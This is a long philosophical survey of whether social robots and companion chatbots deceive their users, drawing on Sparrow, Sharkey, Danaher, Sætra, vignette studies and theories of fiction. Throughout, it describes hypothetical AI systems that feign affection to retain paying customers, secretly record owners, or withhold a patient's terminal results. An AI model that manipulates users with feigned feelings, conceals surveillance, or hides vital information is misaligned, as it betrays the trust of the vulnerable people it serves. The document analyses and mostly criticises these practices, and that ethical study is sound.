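Amanda and Noel Sharkey avoid the problem because they do not think deception requires intention. They point to the baby dolls that some care homes give to people with dementia. The manufacturers made the dolls as children's toys, but many residents come to believe that the doll is a real baby, try to feed it and even give up their beds for it. The Sharkeys count this as deception, but they judge whether a deception is wrong by the harm it does to individuals or society. They regard some deceptions as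 harmless fun and accept that people who know about robotics may enjoy a robot as they would a magic show, without being fooled.

The harms they list vary in who has to be mistaken for the harm to occur:

| Harm named by Sharkey and Sharkey | Who would have to be mistaken |
|---|---|
| Babies left with robots for long periods fail to form secure attachments to human carers | The adults who leave them there |
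| Children miss the give and take of friendship, or come to prefer a companion that always agrees | Perhaps nobody |
| Children and older people tell a robot things that it passes on, or buy things because of it | The user, about who is listening and why |
| Vulnerable adults become anxious about the robot, or neglect other people for it | The user, about what the robot feels |
| Friends, family and care staff spend less time with an older person | The friends, family and staff |
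| Older people follow advice that is wrong for them | The user, about the robot's competence |
| Schools and care homes let robots make decisions beyond their abilities, such as judging children's behaviour | The people in charge |

Most of these harms could occur even if users were only pretending that the robot had feelings. An old man might enjoy pretending, but his daughter might see him chatting happily, decide that he has enough company and visit less. A nursery could overrate a robot's judgment even if nobody there thought that it loved the children. The Sharkeys doubt that a robot could distinguish a child picking up scissors for a craft project from one about to poke them into a toaster.

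The evidence for some of these harms is thin, as Sharkey and Sharkey acknowledge. Nobody could ethically leave babies with robots, so Sharkey and Sharkey rely on studies of Romanian orphanages and on Harry Harlow's experiments, in which young monkeys had only wire or cloth "mothers". Those children and monkeys went without almost all normal care, so we can infer little from their suffering about a child who plays with a robot after school.

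Tom Sorell and Heather Draper define deception much more narrowly. They count a robot as deceptive only if its makers intentionally mislead people into believing it is a real human or animal, and they think this is wrong only if the makers do it to serve their own interests. Paro, the robot seal, is not deceptive by that definition, since it can comfort people who never take it for a real seal. But the definition doesn't cover a resident's belief that Paro loves her, the sort of belief that worries both the Sharkeys and the Sparrows.

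A better objection is that if these deceptions are wrong because they cause harm, it matters little whether anyone was deceived. A child could know every fact about a robot and still prefer it to her classmates because it never argues, and she would have no false belief to correct. The word "deception" is still useful for harms that do depend on a mistake, because it directs attention to what people believe and who could correct them.

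### Companionship "founded on deception"

Malcolm Fisk makes a broader claim than the Sparrows or the Sharkeys. In a 2022 address to the ethics forum of a robotics conference, quoted in *Embodied Conversational Agents*, Fisk argued that robots imitate emotions but cannot have them, and that any companionship a person in a robot's care imagines having with it can therefore "only be founded on deception".

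Because of the "only", one person who feels less alone with a robot while knowing that it feels nothing would be enough to refute the claim. Fisk needs the further premise that nobody can feel accompanied without believing that the companion has feelings, and a child who takes a soft toy to bed is a reason to doubt it. The Sparrows' position is safer because they say only that such happiness depends on delusion in most cases.

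Aylett and colleagues, who quote Fisk in *Embodied Conversational Agents*, reply that context can make a fiction acceptable. They note that asking an actor to appear in a play is different from asking them to pretend to be somebody's close friend at a real party. The example also supports Fisk to some extent, because a robot presented as a companion in someone's living room seems more like the actor at the party. The researchers seem to have recognized this difficulty, since they decided not to give their storytelling agent an invented life history or offer it as a companion.

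### Moved while knowing better

Sætra (2020) argues in *The Parasitic Nature of Social AI* that a robot can deceive even people who know it is a machine. In what he calls full deception, a robot convinces someone, consciously and unconsciously, that it is real. This is easiest with babies, young children and people with dementia. In partial deception, someone understands that the robot is a machine but still responds to it emotionally and socially, for example by hesitating to hurt it. He calls social robots parasitic because they exploit habits that humans evolved for dealing with one another.

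Sætra relates partial deception to the willing suspension of disbelief, but says the suspension is not always willing, since people are often unaware of how the machine affects them. He compares this to an experiment in which a poster of a pair of eyes made people behave more considerately. In a Finnish library, people treated a robot better after the company responsible for it added googly eyes.

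An obvious objection is that people often can't help crying at films, even though they know nobody has died, and few would say the director has wronged them. In the paper reported by Neuroscience News, Roberts likewise treats chatbots as fictional characters. He thinks this explains why people who are fond of a chatbot have few qualms about wiping its memory or switching it off. The explanation seems to fit robots less well, because people apologised to the robotic cat before switching it off.

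The film comparison shows that moving people against their will need not wrong them. It also raises doubt about whether "deception" is the right word. Sætra, writing about robots again in 2021, required an actual false belief, and by that standard partial deception counts only if the unconscious response includes one. The poster example doesn't show that it does, since people may have behaved better without believing, at any level, that the poster could see them.

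Sætra's point about awareness is harder to dismiss. A cinema audience has paid to be moved and knows that the music is there to move them, whereas the library's visitors had agreed to nothing and may not have noticed any effect. Treating a library robot more kindly harms nobody, but a company could use the same sort of cue to get something from the user. In *Is there anything wrong with allowing oneself to feel liked by a chatbot?*, Kaczmarek imagines a man who knows that his chatbot girlfriend is a bot, but not that its makers designed its displays of emotion to sell him the premium version or extract sensitive data. Kaczmarek considers this clearly deceptive. The man may be pretending that the bot adores him, but his pretence does not extend to the purpose of the displays, which he does not know.

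### False beliefs and autonomy

In an essay on chatbots that earned an honourable mention in a 2024 Oxford prize for practical ethics, Beatrice Marchegiani describes autonomy as the ability to act according to one's own values, and gives two tests of whether a false belief undermines it. The intentions test is whether the belief leads a person to do something other than what they intend. A traveller who boards the Cambridge train thinking it goes to Oxford fails to do what she intended. If she wrongly thinks her Oxford train continues to Manchester, she still gets to Oxford and her mistake does not matter. The materiality test, adapted from a 2015 British ruling on medical consent, is whether a reasonable person in her position would have taken the missing information into account.

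Marchegiani compares undisclosed chatbots to the "hi mum" scam, in which a fraudster texts a parent, claims to be their child and asks for money. In another example, a user called Smith is patient with a help-desk chatbot and tells it about herself because she thinks it is a person who has feelings and will use judgment about what she says. She intends to be considerate to someone, but fails because the chatbot is not a person.

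The essay concerns users who take the chatbot for a human, but both tests can also apply to people who know they are talking to a machine. Suppose a woman leaves dinner with friends early because she thinks her robot is lonely. She means to relieve its distress, but it has none, so her mistake keeps her action from doing what she intended. Or suppose a man tells a virtual human about his illness, not realising that the company's staff can read the conversation. Most people would want to know that before speaking.

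If the woman is knowingly pretending that the robot is lonely, and goes home because she enjoys the game, she is doing what she means to do and her problem disappears. Pretending would not solve the man's problem, because he could treat the virtual human as pure fiction and still be wrong about who reads his words.

Marchegiani's argument seems weaker when applied to ordinary politeness. People often say "please" out of habit, without intending to spare anyone's feelings, so a mistake about the listener does not defeat any such intention. Fischer's observation that much emotional expression is conventional supports this reply. The reply does not extend to money or secrets, which people seldom hand over just to be polite.

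Users might also knowingly give up some of their autonomy. *Simulated Affection, Engineered Trust* (2025) cites earlier research on chatbots and AI assistants that describes users consciously giving a system control over their beliefs and actions. If that is a loss of autonomy, it does not depend on a false belief about what the system is.

### Objections that need no false belief

Some of the critics' other arguments would apply even to a user who had no false beliefs. Sparrow holds that love and grief are worth having only when they have a suitable object, and that a robot deserves only the feelings appropriate to a car, a wristwatch or an antique settee. He calls anything more "morally deplorable sentimentality". The comparison with films is a strong objection to this. A viewer cries over the character rather than the screen, and an owner who is pretending may feel affection for the imagined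 dog rather than the plastic one. Sparrow also says that people could love a robot pet only if they believed it loved them back, but readers love fictional characters without believing this.

Sparrow has a better case against people who half pretend and half believe. Kaczmarek discusses a man who knows that his chatbot girlfriend is a bot but lets her declarations make him feel attractive. Kaczmarek thinks that people have some duty to avoid being wrong about themselves and the world. Other values can outweigh that duty, though, and people who breach it rarely deserve blame. The man can fairly tell himself that he shouldn't settle for a simulation, but other people may not be entitled to tell him so. This verdict is much milder than Sparrow's and seems about right for a fault that may harm nobody.

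*AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* (2025) argues that people who treat a chatbot as an equal debase themselves, even if they don't intend to. On that view, people who only pretend to treat it as an equal would debase themselves too. But Candice Bergen did not debase herself when a ventriloquist's dummy invited her to go dancing and she accepted, because everyone could see it was a game. The argument is more convincing when people have no choice, as when a company makes customers plead with a chatbot for a refund.

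The loss of human contact is more serious. The Sparrows expect care homes under financial pressure to replace staff with robots, whatever the designers intend. Residents would then lose everyday contact with people who take their wishes seriously, such as a cleaner who asks where to put a chair. A robot can put the chair in the same place, and the resident can pretend that it respects her, but she will not have dealt with another person. The Sparrows propose asking older people what they would prefer once they fully understand what the robots are, with shorter hours of human care among the options. They think it highly unlikely that older people would accept robots in most of the proposed roles.

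## The view that only some deceptions matter

Danaher thinks critics of affectionate robots are worrying about the wrong thing. In his view, a robot usually deceives nobody by acting fond of its owner, but it does deceive its owner if it secretly films them, and the owner's friendship with it makes the filming worse.

His definition of robot deception has three parts. The robot gives a signal through speech, behaviour or appearance. The signal goes against what people normally expect of such signals, usually because it is false or misleading. And this serves some further purpose, either the robot's or someone else's. He leaves out conscious intention, partly because people may be wrong about whether robots have intentions.

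He then sorts deceptions by what the signal is about. External state deception concerns the world outside the robot, as when a diagnostic robot misleads patients about their health to sell them treatment they don't need. Superficial state deception signals an ability or inner state the robot lacks, while hidden state deception conceals one it has.

Danaher spends little time on external state deception because he thinks the rules for people who lie about such things should also apply to robots. He is more concerned that critics confuse superficial state deception with hidden state deception. A robot with painted eyes may seem to see when it can't, but it conceals nothing, whereas a robot that looks away while a hidden camera keeps recording is concealing something, even if its eyes also work.

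### Whether consistent affection is enough

Danaher defends robot affection with a theory he calls ethical behaviourism. Under this theory, people should judge what a robot feels or intends, for moral purposes, by its outward behaviour and appearance. If a robot consistently acts as though it cares for someone, that person is justified in treating the care as real, and so the robot's affectionate signals are not false. Danaher claims only that behaviour is the best evidence of love anyone has, not that love is nothing more than behaviour.

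Danaher knows that he loves his partner because he feels it, but she can judge only by what he does. If behaviour is good enough evidence for her, he sees no reason to demand more of a robot. Some people lack much of the usual brain tissue but behave much like everyone else, and nobody would dismiss their feelings after seeing a scan. This responds to the objection that his partner also knows he has a human brain. Danaher adds that when we are unsure which features matter morally, we should err on the side of including too many beings.

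The behaviour has to be consistent and reasonably complete. Painted eyes are poor evidence that a robot can see, but following people round the room and describing their clothes would be much better evidence. A robot that professes affection and then acts against its owner's interests may be a false friend. If it professes affection but does only a few of the things friends do, Danaher would call the affection incomplete rather than fake. Rea, which ignores many of the replies to its small talk, would do badly by this standard.

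The main objection is that the same behaviour can have different causes. A husband's tenderness is evidence of love because people who are tender for years usually do love each other. If his wife learns that he will inherit a fortune if they stay married, the same tenderness becomes weaker evidence. Companies build companion robots to act affectionately because customers like affection, and the robots would act that way whether or not they felt anything. Language models learn endearments from text that people wrote, so they too could use them without feeling anything. Danaher's reply about brain tissue doesn't answer this objection, which is about why the behaviour occurs, not what the body is made of.

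Danaher also relies on evidence from inside the machine when he discusses hidden cameras. The robot's behaviour may give no hint of a camera, so someone has to open the case to find it. An engineer who does that could also read the program and find that the robot says "I missed you" whenever the front door opens after six o'clock. It is hard to see why only the camera should count as evidence.

His appeal to caution doesn't help much here either. Although caution is a good reason not to kick a robot that might feel pain, it is a poor reason to assure a lonely man that the robot loves him, because he is the one harmed if that is false.

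*Social Robots and Society* describes a wider disagreement among philosophers about whether robots deserve moral consideration. Some ask whether robots have morally relevant properties or only imitate them, and others ask how people relate to robots. Danaher's theory may be a reasonable guide to how we should treat a robot, but that would not show that a user's belief in the robot's love is true.

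Superficial state deception can also lead to overtrust, as *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025) points out.

### Betrayal by a companion

Danaher's account of hidden state deception draws on the philosopher Avishai Margalit, who distinguishes "thin" from "thick" relations. A purchase in a shop is a thin relation, with few obligations beyond the terms of the deal. Friends and family have thick relations, held together by shared history and a sense of belonging, and owe one another loyalty. Betrayal gives the betrayed person good reason to reconsider what a thick relation meant. It typically involves a third party, such as the lover in an affair.

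Danaher thinks a companion robot can have a thick relation with its user. Companies sell such robots as friends and carers, and a robot that laughs with people and helps them over the years can become part of their history. If it also records them for a marketing department, the company betrays them as a lover might. Danaher therefore considers this worse than the same company tracking the same person through a website. A coffee-making robot in a café would normally have only a thin relation with its customers, so he would not treat its spying as the same sort of betrayal.

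He points out that, ironically, critics cannot easily explain what is especially bad about a robot companion that spies if all friendship with robots is fake. He therefore needs ethical behaviourism to show that the friendship can be genuine.

But false friends can betray people too. An undercover police officer who befriends an activist may never have cared about her, but she can still feel betrayed when she finds out, because she trusted him. Similarly, an owner whose robot feels nothing may have confided in it because it seemed loyal. So one can accept Danaher's conclusion about spying while rejecting his defence of robot affection. He also mentions the duties of loyalty that lawyers owe their clients, which don't depend on friendship. He thinks the law applies such duties to too few relationships, but extending them to companion robots would avoid the dispute about what robots feel.

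### Tactful falsehoods and whose goal they serve

The philosopher Alistair Isaac and the computer scientist Will Bridewell argue in *White Lies and Silver Tongues* (2017) that social robots need to be able to deceive. As Danaher explains their account, conversations have "standing norms", which are shared expectations about what speakers are trying to do. Usually people expect one another to be truthful, relevant and clear, but sometimes rapport matters more. When a friend asks what you thought of their poem, you might reply, "you must have put a lot of work into it." Isaac and Bridewell think this evasion meets the expected standards of conversation.

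In Isaac and Bridewell's view, a speaker deceives by breaking the norms of a conversation to serve an ulterior purpose. The speaker might lie, distract someone with an irrelevant truth, or flatter them without caring whether the flattery is true. Whether the deception is wrong depends on its purpose. People who lied to the Nazis about the Jews hidden in their basements did nothing wrong, and a robot in the same position should lie too. Isaac and Bridewell also count smooth social integration among the goods that can justify a robot's deception.

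Indurkhya (2023), in *Ethical Aspects of Faking Emotions in Chatbots and Social Robots*, gives the everyday example of Jane, who is learning to walk again after breaking her leg and despairs of ever walking normally. Her rehabilitation robot could tell her truthfully that she is 10 per cent slower than yesterday, or falsely that she is 5 per cent faster. Or it could find something that really has improved, such as her posture, and praise that. Indurkhya thinks this kind of tact is perhaps the most effective approach in such cases but also the hardest to program, because the robot must be able to assess her posture.

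In another example, Karen, who is in her nineties, asks her companion robot whether her test results have arrived. They have, and they show that she may have only weeks to live. Indurkhya proposes a tactful answer in which the robot says it will check for the report later and offers her a cup of tea. This seems much worse than praising Jane's posture, because Karen will think that the robot has no news, at a time when she might want to call her family.

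Isaac and Bridewell judge such cases by the goal behind them, so they must assume that someone can identify the goal and that it is the right person's goal. Danaher uses Edmond Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac* to raise this problem. Cyrano writes love letters for the handsome Christian to send as his own, and Roxane falls in love with a man who doesn't exist. Danaher says we should always ask whose motives a robot's signals really serve.

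A deception may serve several interests at once. An encouraging remark to Jane could help her recover, help the clinic discharge her on time and help the manufacturer sell more robots. Smooth social integration benefits manufacturers as well as users. Indurkhya notes that if Karen's robot nudges her to see a doctor, its software's makers may have a reason to favour one provider over another. The principle protects users only if their interests come first when these goals conflict, and if someone outside the company can check that they do. In Karen's case, it also matters whether she would want to know, even if her robot's makers meant the evasion kindly.

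### How people judge each type

In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) tested how people judge Danaher's three types of deception. They recruited 507 people online and gave each one of three short stories to read. After removing incomplete or irrelevant responses, they analysed data from 498 people.

In the external state story, Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease, asks her home-care robot when her husband will be back. He died about three years ago, but the robot says he will be home soon. In the hidden state story, a robot housekeeper films Alex, a guest in a rented house, without Alex's knowledge. In the superficial state story, a robot working in a shop helps Anita carry a couch and says it will be sore tomorrow, though it cannot feel anything. Anita is concerned, so she tells it to stop and asks another worker to help.

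| Story | Called the robot's behaviour deceptive | Average deceptiveness (0 to 100) | Average approval (−100 to +100) | Said the behaviour was not justifiable | Thought nobody else deceived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie about Maria's husband | 93 of 169 | 62.4 | +22.7 | 10 | 132 |
| Secret filming of Alex | 117 of 161 | 78.3 | −74.6 | 58 | 32 |
| Pretended soreness | 92 of 166 | 60.4 | −39.3 | 38 | 123 |

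The researchers also asked how participants would justify what the robot did. For the lie to Maria, 64 people mentioned preventing harm and 34 mentioned sparing her feelings. For the filming, 23 mentioned safety or the recent robberies described in the story, and 15 suggested the robot was checking its own cleaning. For the pretended soreness, 44 said the robot was trying to bond with its colleagues. As Isaac and Bridewell would expect, people justified deception by its goal, but they did not find every goal good enough.

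Of the people who read about the filming, 111 named the owner or manager of the house when asked who else had deceived anyone, and 16 named the robot's programmer or creator. In the other two stories, most people named nobody besides the robot. Some of them said the robot was only following its programming but still did not accuse the programmer of deception. This is hard to reconcile with Clark and Fischer's claim that people hold a robot's authorities responsible for what it does. People seem more willing to do so when they can easily see who benefits.

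The results support Danaher about secret filming but not about pretended feelings. Readers found the robot's pretence of soreness about as deceptive as the lie to Maria, and they disapproved of it much more. Danaher could reply that readers were told outright that the robot had no feelings, which settles the question ethical behaviourism is meant to answer. The pretence also left another worker to carry the couch, and readers might have minded it less if the robot had complained but kept lifting.

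Vignettes are useful for studying deceptions that would be wrong to stage, such as secretly filming guests. They show that people judge these cases differently and what reasons people give. They cannot show that the type of deception caused the difference, because each type had only one story and the stories differed in many other ways. A hidden camera in a clock might have angered readers just as much as one in a robot. In each group, more than a quarter of participants did not identify the intended deception when asked what behaviour they had been judging.

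Readers of a vignette also know things that the person in the story doesn't, such as the presence of a camera that Alex never learns about. Their disapproval is therefore weak evidence of whether they would have noticed the filming themselves, or how they would feel on finding out about it later. Rosero and colleagues mention a similar real case, in which Roomba vacuum cleaners being tested in people's homes took pictures of the occupants, including some on the toilet, and the images ended up in social media groups. The manufacturer, iRobot, said that the people had agreed to the recording.

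### Two ways of grading deception

Other researchers distinguish degrees of deception. *Reframing Deception for Human-Centered AI* (Umbrello and Natale, 2024) separates "banal" from "strong" deception. *Digital media and the banalization of deception* (Natale, 2024) uses "banal deception" for deceptive mechanisms that are part of how media technologies normally work. A voice assistant with a woman's name and a cheerful manner would be an example. Umbrello and Natale say that research has mostly treated deception as exceptional, something that happens when technology fails or someone uses it maliciously. But people readily attribute gender, personality and empathy to any system that talks to them, even if nobody meant them harm. Umbrello and Natale want designers to use banal deception for social good while avoiding its risks.

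In *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (2026), Babel, Saunderson and Rismani propose a more detailed scheme with four levels. A system's level depends on whether it claims to be humanlike, to have agency or to have selfhood. Agency means acting independently towards a goal. Selfhood means having a lasting identity, with emotions and desires of its own. Each level includes the claims of the one below it.

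| Level | Sample phrase | What the system claims | Where it might be acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no deception | "Beep. Boop." | Nothing human | Cleaning robots, delivery robots, drones |
| 1, transparent | "I'm just a machine" | Humanlike features, but no agency | Most applications |
| 2, implicit | "I'll think about it" | Humanlike features and agency | Where there is a strong reason, such as helping children learn |
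| 3, explicit | "I love our chats" | Humanlike features, agency and selfhood | Rare emergencies, such as preventing a suicide |

"I'm just a machine" is true, but it belongs at Level 1 because the system saying it has a humanlike face, voice or manner. "I'll think about it" suggests that someone is there to think, without claiming any feelings. A system that says "I love our chats" claims to have an emotion, and Babel and colleagues place Replika, a companion chatbot that says it loves and misses its users, at the same level.

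The boundary between Levels 2 and 3 is unclear. Babel and colleagues give "I believe in you! Keep going!" as an example of a Level 2 exercise coach, yet they place claims to have beliefs at Level 3. One added sentence can also change the level. A robot vacuum cleaner that says "I love to vacuum!" is at Level 3, but it drops to Level 1 if it adds that it was joking and cannot really love things.

Umbrello and Natale see much of this behaviour as a normal part of talking machines that designers can put to good use, while Babel and colleagues want designers to justify each step above Level 1. Their levels depend on what a system claims rather than what its users believe. This makes the scheme easy to apply to a script before anyone has used the product, but it does not show whether anyone is deceived. A user who treats "I love our chats" as a line in a game forms no false belief, though the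 phrase is still at Level 3.

The levels cover only deception about being humanlike, so they exclude the kind that worries Danaher most. A cleaning robot that never spoke and secretly filmed guests could be at Level 0, which the scheme labels "No Deception". A robot with a hidden operator could still be at Level 1 if it said it was just a machine.

Babel and colleagues also require users to consent at every level, through a conversation about the system's goals, methods and risks. This is hard to reconcile with their examples of acceptable Level 3 deception, such as a robot that tells a suicidal person "I will miss you if you die." They say that persuasion in such extreme cases may depend on the person perceiving the system as sentient, but someone who understood and agreed to the method beforehand has good reason not to believe the robot.

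### What experiments have found

A 2025 systematic review by Esposito, Rossi and Rossi, *Deception in HRI and its Implications*, covers 16 studies with 2,663 participants, 1,565 of them in a single study. The reviewers left out accidental deception and experiments in which people judged the deception of someone else, as in Rosero and colleagues' vignettes. The studies measured such different things that the reviewers could not combine the results into an overall estimate.

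People often trusted a robot less after it deceived them. In one experiment, a robot denied its own mistake and blamed its human partner, who then gave it fewer tokens in a game that measured trust. In another, a robot lied about police on a simulated drive, and people's trust in it fell after they found out, whichever apology it gave.

Deception also made some interactions more enjoyable. Students found a robot more engaging when it cheated at rock-paper-scissors. They tended to think it was cheating deliberately if it changed its hand after seeing theirs, but that it had made a mistake if it only announced the wrong result. Robots whose movements disguised where they were going seemed more entertaining but less trustworthy.

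Even playful deception can reduce trust. In *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025), a later experiment with similarly mixed results, people enjoyed playful, deceptive handovers more than straightforward ones and thought the robot more competent, but rated it less reliable, transparent and benevolent.

Pretended feelings had milder effects. People did more exercise repetitions with a robot that said it was excited to work with them, or claimed to share their preferences, than with one that didn't make social conversation. Most thought such robots were either not deceptive or deceptive in an acceptable way, and those who saw no deception often said that a robot was only a machine. In another study, a robot reacted with happy surprise to older people's answers in a test, even when they had made several mistakes. The participants performed no better, but found the task less demanding.

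Esposito and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as low to moderate. Many of the studies took place in universities, and several had fewer than 50 participants. The review also cannot show whether hidden state deception is worse than superficial state deception, because it groups them together. The reviewers grouped them because they accept Sætra's objection that people infer a robot's hidden states from its superficial ones. For example, someone who sees a robot look away concludes that it has stopped watching.

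The reviewers also note that few researchers have studied concealment. In one experiment on it, 20 people felt outwitted by a robot that moved slowly at first and then much faster than they expected. None of the 16 studies tested how people react to discovering that a robot companion has been recording them.

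## What film, theatre and fiction permit, and where the comparison fails

Students found a robot more engaging when it cheated at rock-paper-scissors, but they would be unlikely to enjoy a bank's robot cheating them over a loan. The setting seems to matter at least as much as the type of falsehood. In *Embodied Conversational Agents*, Aylett and colleagues defend lifelike agents by comparing the false impression that an agent is alive to the deception in a work of fiction, which they call "licensed by context".

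### What the context changes

Aylett and colleagues adopt Clark and Fischer's view that agents are depictions, and so class them with plays, novels and feature films. People have long feared that such works deceive, and sometimes they do. One has to know the context to tell whether a film is propaganda, or whether a man with a tall story is an entertainer or delusional. Aylett and colleagues imagine an actor who poses as the host's close friend at a real party. The actor could say "I've known her for twenty years" there or on stage. A theatre audience would learn something about a character from the line, but a party guest would come to believe something false about the host and might lend her money because of it.

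The setting also changes what trust means. Passengers need a flight-booking system to get the dates right. Filmgoers know that a historical drama departs from the record, but they may trust its director to be consistent and entertaining, and to convey some other kind of truth about the event. Standard questionnaires about trust in computers cover topics such as deception, dependability and security, but don't account for people who willingly play along with a character. Aylett and colleagues want the questionnaires to cover make-believe as well. In their own storytelling app, they allow fiction about the character but not about the app or the purpose of the study.

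Their example of propaganda shows that knowing something is a depiction is not enough to prevent false beliefs. The audience of a propaganda film knows that it is watching actors, but may still go home with false beliefs about an enemy. Aylett and colleagues don't specify which features of a context make a fiction acceptable, and a living room lacks the cues that a theatre provides, such as a stage and a ticket office.

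### Pretending to assert something

In *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse*, Searle (1975) asks how novelists can write untrue sentences without lying. He compares a *New York Times* report by Eileen Shanahan with the opening of Iris Murdoch's novel *The Red and the Green*. Shanahan reported that government officials had rejected an idea of President Nixon's about property taxes, while Murdoch described a second lieutenant pottering in a garden near Dublin on a Sunday in April 1916.

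Both writers used words with their ordinary meanings, but Shanahan was making assertions. Anyone who asserts something vouches for its truth and for their own belief in it, and must be able to give evidence or reasons. It must also be something that isn't already obvious to both sides. Readers could fairly complain if they discovered that Shanahan had no evidence, but not if they searched the army's records and couldn't find Murdoch's lieutenant.

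Searle concludes that Murdoch was only pretending to make assertions, and he distinguishes two senses of "pretend". Someone who pretends to be Nixon to get the Secret Service to let him into the White House is trying to deceive, while someone who does so in a game of charades is not. Novelists pretend in the second sense. Shared conventions allow this by suspending the usual commitments without changing what the words mean. Searle adds that a person who didn't understand these conventions would think fiction was merely lying.

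In Searle's view, whether a text is fiction depends on its author's intention, not on its wording. A play and a fraud could contain the same lines, so a transcript of Rea's small talk cannot show whether it was fiction. A language model's lines have no author to form such an intention, but the company behind the character may want customers either to join in a game or to believe what they hear. Even a company that sincerely means to offer fiction can mislead a listener who doesn't know the conventions. Searle's account explains what fiction is but does not address when it is fair to its audience.

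In *Frame Analysis*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1974) uses "frame" to mean people's sense of what is going on. In a "keying", people turn one activity into another that resembles it, as children do when they play at fighting, and everyone taking part understands the difference. In a "fabrication", one or more people arrange things so that others will have a false belief about what is going on. Some fabrications are benign, such as practical jokes and psychology experiments, and others exploit the people they fool.

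The actor on stage takes part in a keying, and the actor at the party takes part in a fabrication. A conversation with an agent can include both. For the man in Kaczmarek's example, his chatbot girlfriend's affection may be a keying, but its hidden sales purpose is a fabrication.

### Designers and users as co-performers

Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena*, compares talking machines to stage magic. He takes the comparison from Bruce Tognazzini, a software designer who worked for Apple. Tognazzini pointed out in 1993 that a magician plays a character with supernatural powers but doesn't claim to have them outside the theatre. Similarly, a computer can present a warm character even though it has no warmth itself. Tognazzini thought that if designers were as honest as magicians, people would not feel used when they learned that the computer was "nothing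 but a very fast idiot".

Coeckelbergh finds this rule attractive. The rule would require designers both to create the illusion and to reveal it, and he thinks roboticists today often neglect the second task. Researchers may be happy to show visitors how a robot works in the laboratory, but companies hide the tricks in the robots they sell.

Coeckelbergh also thinks the comparison with a magic show makes users seem too passive. Someone playing the phone game Pokémon Go crosses a real street to catch an imaginary creature, and has one experience rather than a real one and an illusory one. He sees several performances in the use of a companion robot, including those of the designer who writes the code, the user who talks to the robot and the company that wants the user's data. Since there would be no show without the user, he regards designers and users as co-performers who share responsibility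 for it. He would ask whether the performance and its consequences are good, rather than whether the robot's friendship is real. People might decide, for example, that stories of friendship with robots are fine for adults but not for young children.

This describes Beth's toast with Smooth well, because the robot could not have drunk with her unless she had raised her glass. But performers usually know what production they are in. A user cannot share responsibility for a company's data collection if nobody has told her about it. Coeckelbergh says people generally know and accept that there is a show, but critics of the make-believe view dispute this. He also says a failed performance of emotion is harmless if everyone knew it was a show, but a problem if somebody claimed the machine really had emotions. So he still needs to ask what people believed and who told them, even if he avoids the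 word "deception".

### Four conditions for an acceptable fiction

These arguments suggest four conditions under which a fiction can be untrue without wronging its audience. The list is a synthesis, and none of the writers proposes all four.

- The audience knows the frame. Goffman's keying requires this, and so does Tognazzini's rule of honesty.
- The audience can leave. Tognazzini's rule assumes that spectators go home after the show. Coeckelbergh, who compares them to the prisoners in Plato's cave, describes the honest magician as freeing them when the performance is over.
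- The audience knows who made the fiction. This comes from Clark and Fischer, who hold that people distinguish a character from the authorities responsible for it.
- False claims do not lead the audience into real decisions. This follows from Searle's account of assertion. Novelists escape the usual commitments because they are not asking readers to rely on what they write. Someone who does want listeners to rely on a statement takes those commitments on again.

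The conditions are not equally strict. Many people have enjoyed anonymous novels without harm, so knowing who made a fiction matters mainly when the maker wants something from the audience. A fiction that meets all four conditions could still be cruel or degrading, because they concern only whether its untruths mislead anyone in a way that matters.

### "I missed you" in four settings

The conditions give different results for the same three words, depending on who says them and when.

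| Who says "I missed you" | Does the listener know the frame? | Can they leave? | Do they know who made it? | Could a false claim affect a real decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A robot in a play | Yes | Yes, at the end if not before | Yes, from the programme | No |
| A storytelling agent in a care home | It depends on the resident and perhaps on the day | Perhaps only with help from staff | The staff do, but the resident may not | Yes, if she stays in to keep it company |
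| A companion whose user is cancelling a subscription | Usually | Yes, but the words make it harder | They know the company, but perhaps not why the line appears now | Yes, whether to go on paying |
| An agent posing as human | No | They can end the conversation, but do not know there is a fiction to leave | No | Yes, any decision that depends on its being a person |

In the play, the robot tells another character that it missed them. The audience watches this exchange and doesn't have to decide how to respond.

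The care home is harder to judge because the same script can mislead one resident and not another. A resident who enjoys the greeting and can say, if asked, that the agent is a machine is in much the same position as a reader of a storybook. Another resident might turn down an outing because she thinks the agent would be lonely.

The companion character says it will miss the user just as he is cancelling and the company is about to lose a customer. He may know that software doesn't miss anyone. If Ophelia turned to the audience in the middle of *Hamlet* and begged them to renew their theatre membership, they would at once recognise an appeal from the management. With the companion, the character makes the appeal and the company gets the money. The words haven't misled the user if he stays because he enjoys the game, but if he stays because he would feel cruel to leave, his decision depends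 on a false claim. He may not know which of these is his reason.

The agent posing as human is like the Nixon impersonator at the gates of the White House. Even if it left out "I missed you" and said only true things, it would deceive the listener, who would still believe a person was saying them.

### Where agents differ from plays

The philosopher Tom Roberts develops the comparison with fiction in *Talkative AI and the fiction of artificial minds*, the 2026 paper that Neuroscience News reported. It is about systems that converse in text. Roberts first questions whether such systems have minds, because many mental states, such as emotions, perceptions and bodily awareness, seem closely connected with being a living creature. A social robot at least has sensors and moving parts, though it has no hunger or heartbeat to feel. Roberts argues that the thoughts and experiences people attribute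 to an AI in conversation are often make-believe.

The University of Exeter press release *"Fictional" chatbots help explain popularity of artificial intelligence* presents this as the reason people are so comfortable with chatbots, and suggests that users don't worry about a chatbot being bored or lonely while they are away. These conjectures are plausible, but Roberts supports his proposal with philosophical argument, and it would take a survey or experiment to show how many people think this way. If hardly anyone worried about a chatbot being lonely, messages such as "I missed you" would probably do little to retain customers.

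Roberts himself says these fictions are unusual because they are interactive, involve the user personally, and mix the real and imaginary worlds. He adds that the user helps to create them and that they have no author in the traditional sense. Three of the differences between agents and plays bear directly on deception.

Agents address the user personally, which characters in plays and films do not normally do. This alone does not ruin the comparison, because video games also respond to the individual player. In *Cyberpunk 2077*, a major character behaves differently later on if the player betrays them. But that betrayal happens only in the game, whereas people tell companions about things that really happened to them. A user who says "My mother died in March" is making a sincere assertion, with all the commitments that Searle describes. When the agent replies "I'm so sorry", at most somebody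 is pretending to sympathise. The user may be completely in earnest, unlike a player in a game of charades, where both sides are pretending.

A conversation with a companion also has no built-in ending. At the end of a play, the actors bow as themselves, including those whose characters died. Soap operas can run for decades, but each episode ends and viewers can read interviews with the cast. A companion is available at any hour, and a user who asks whether it really cares about her will usually get the answer from the same character. She can close the app or switch off the robot, but she has to choose when, and the character may try to change her mind.

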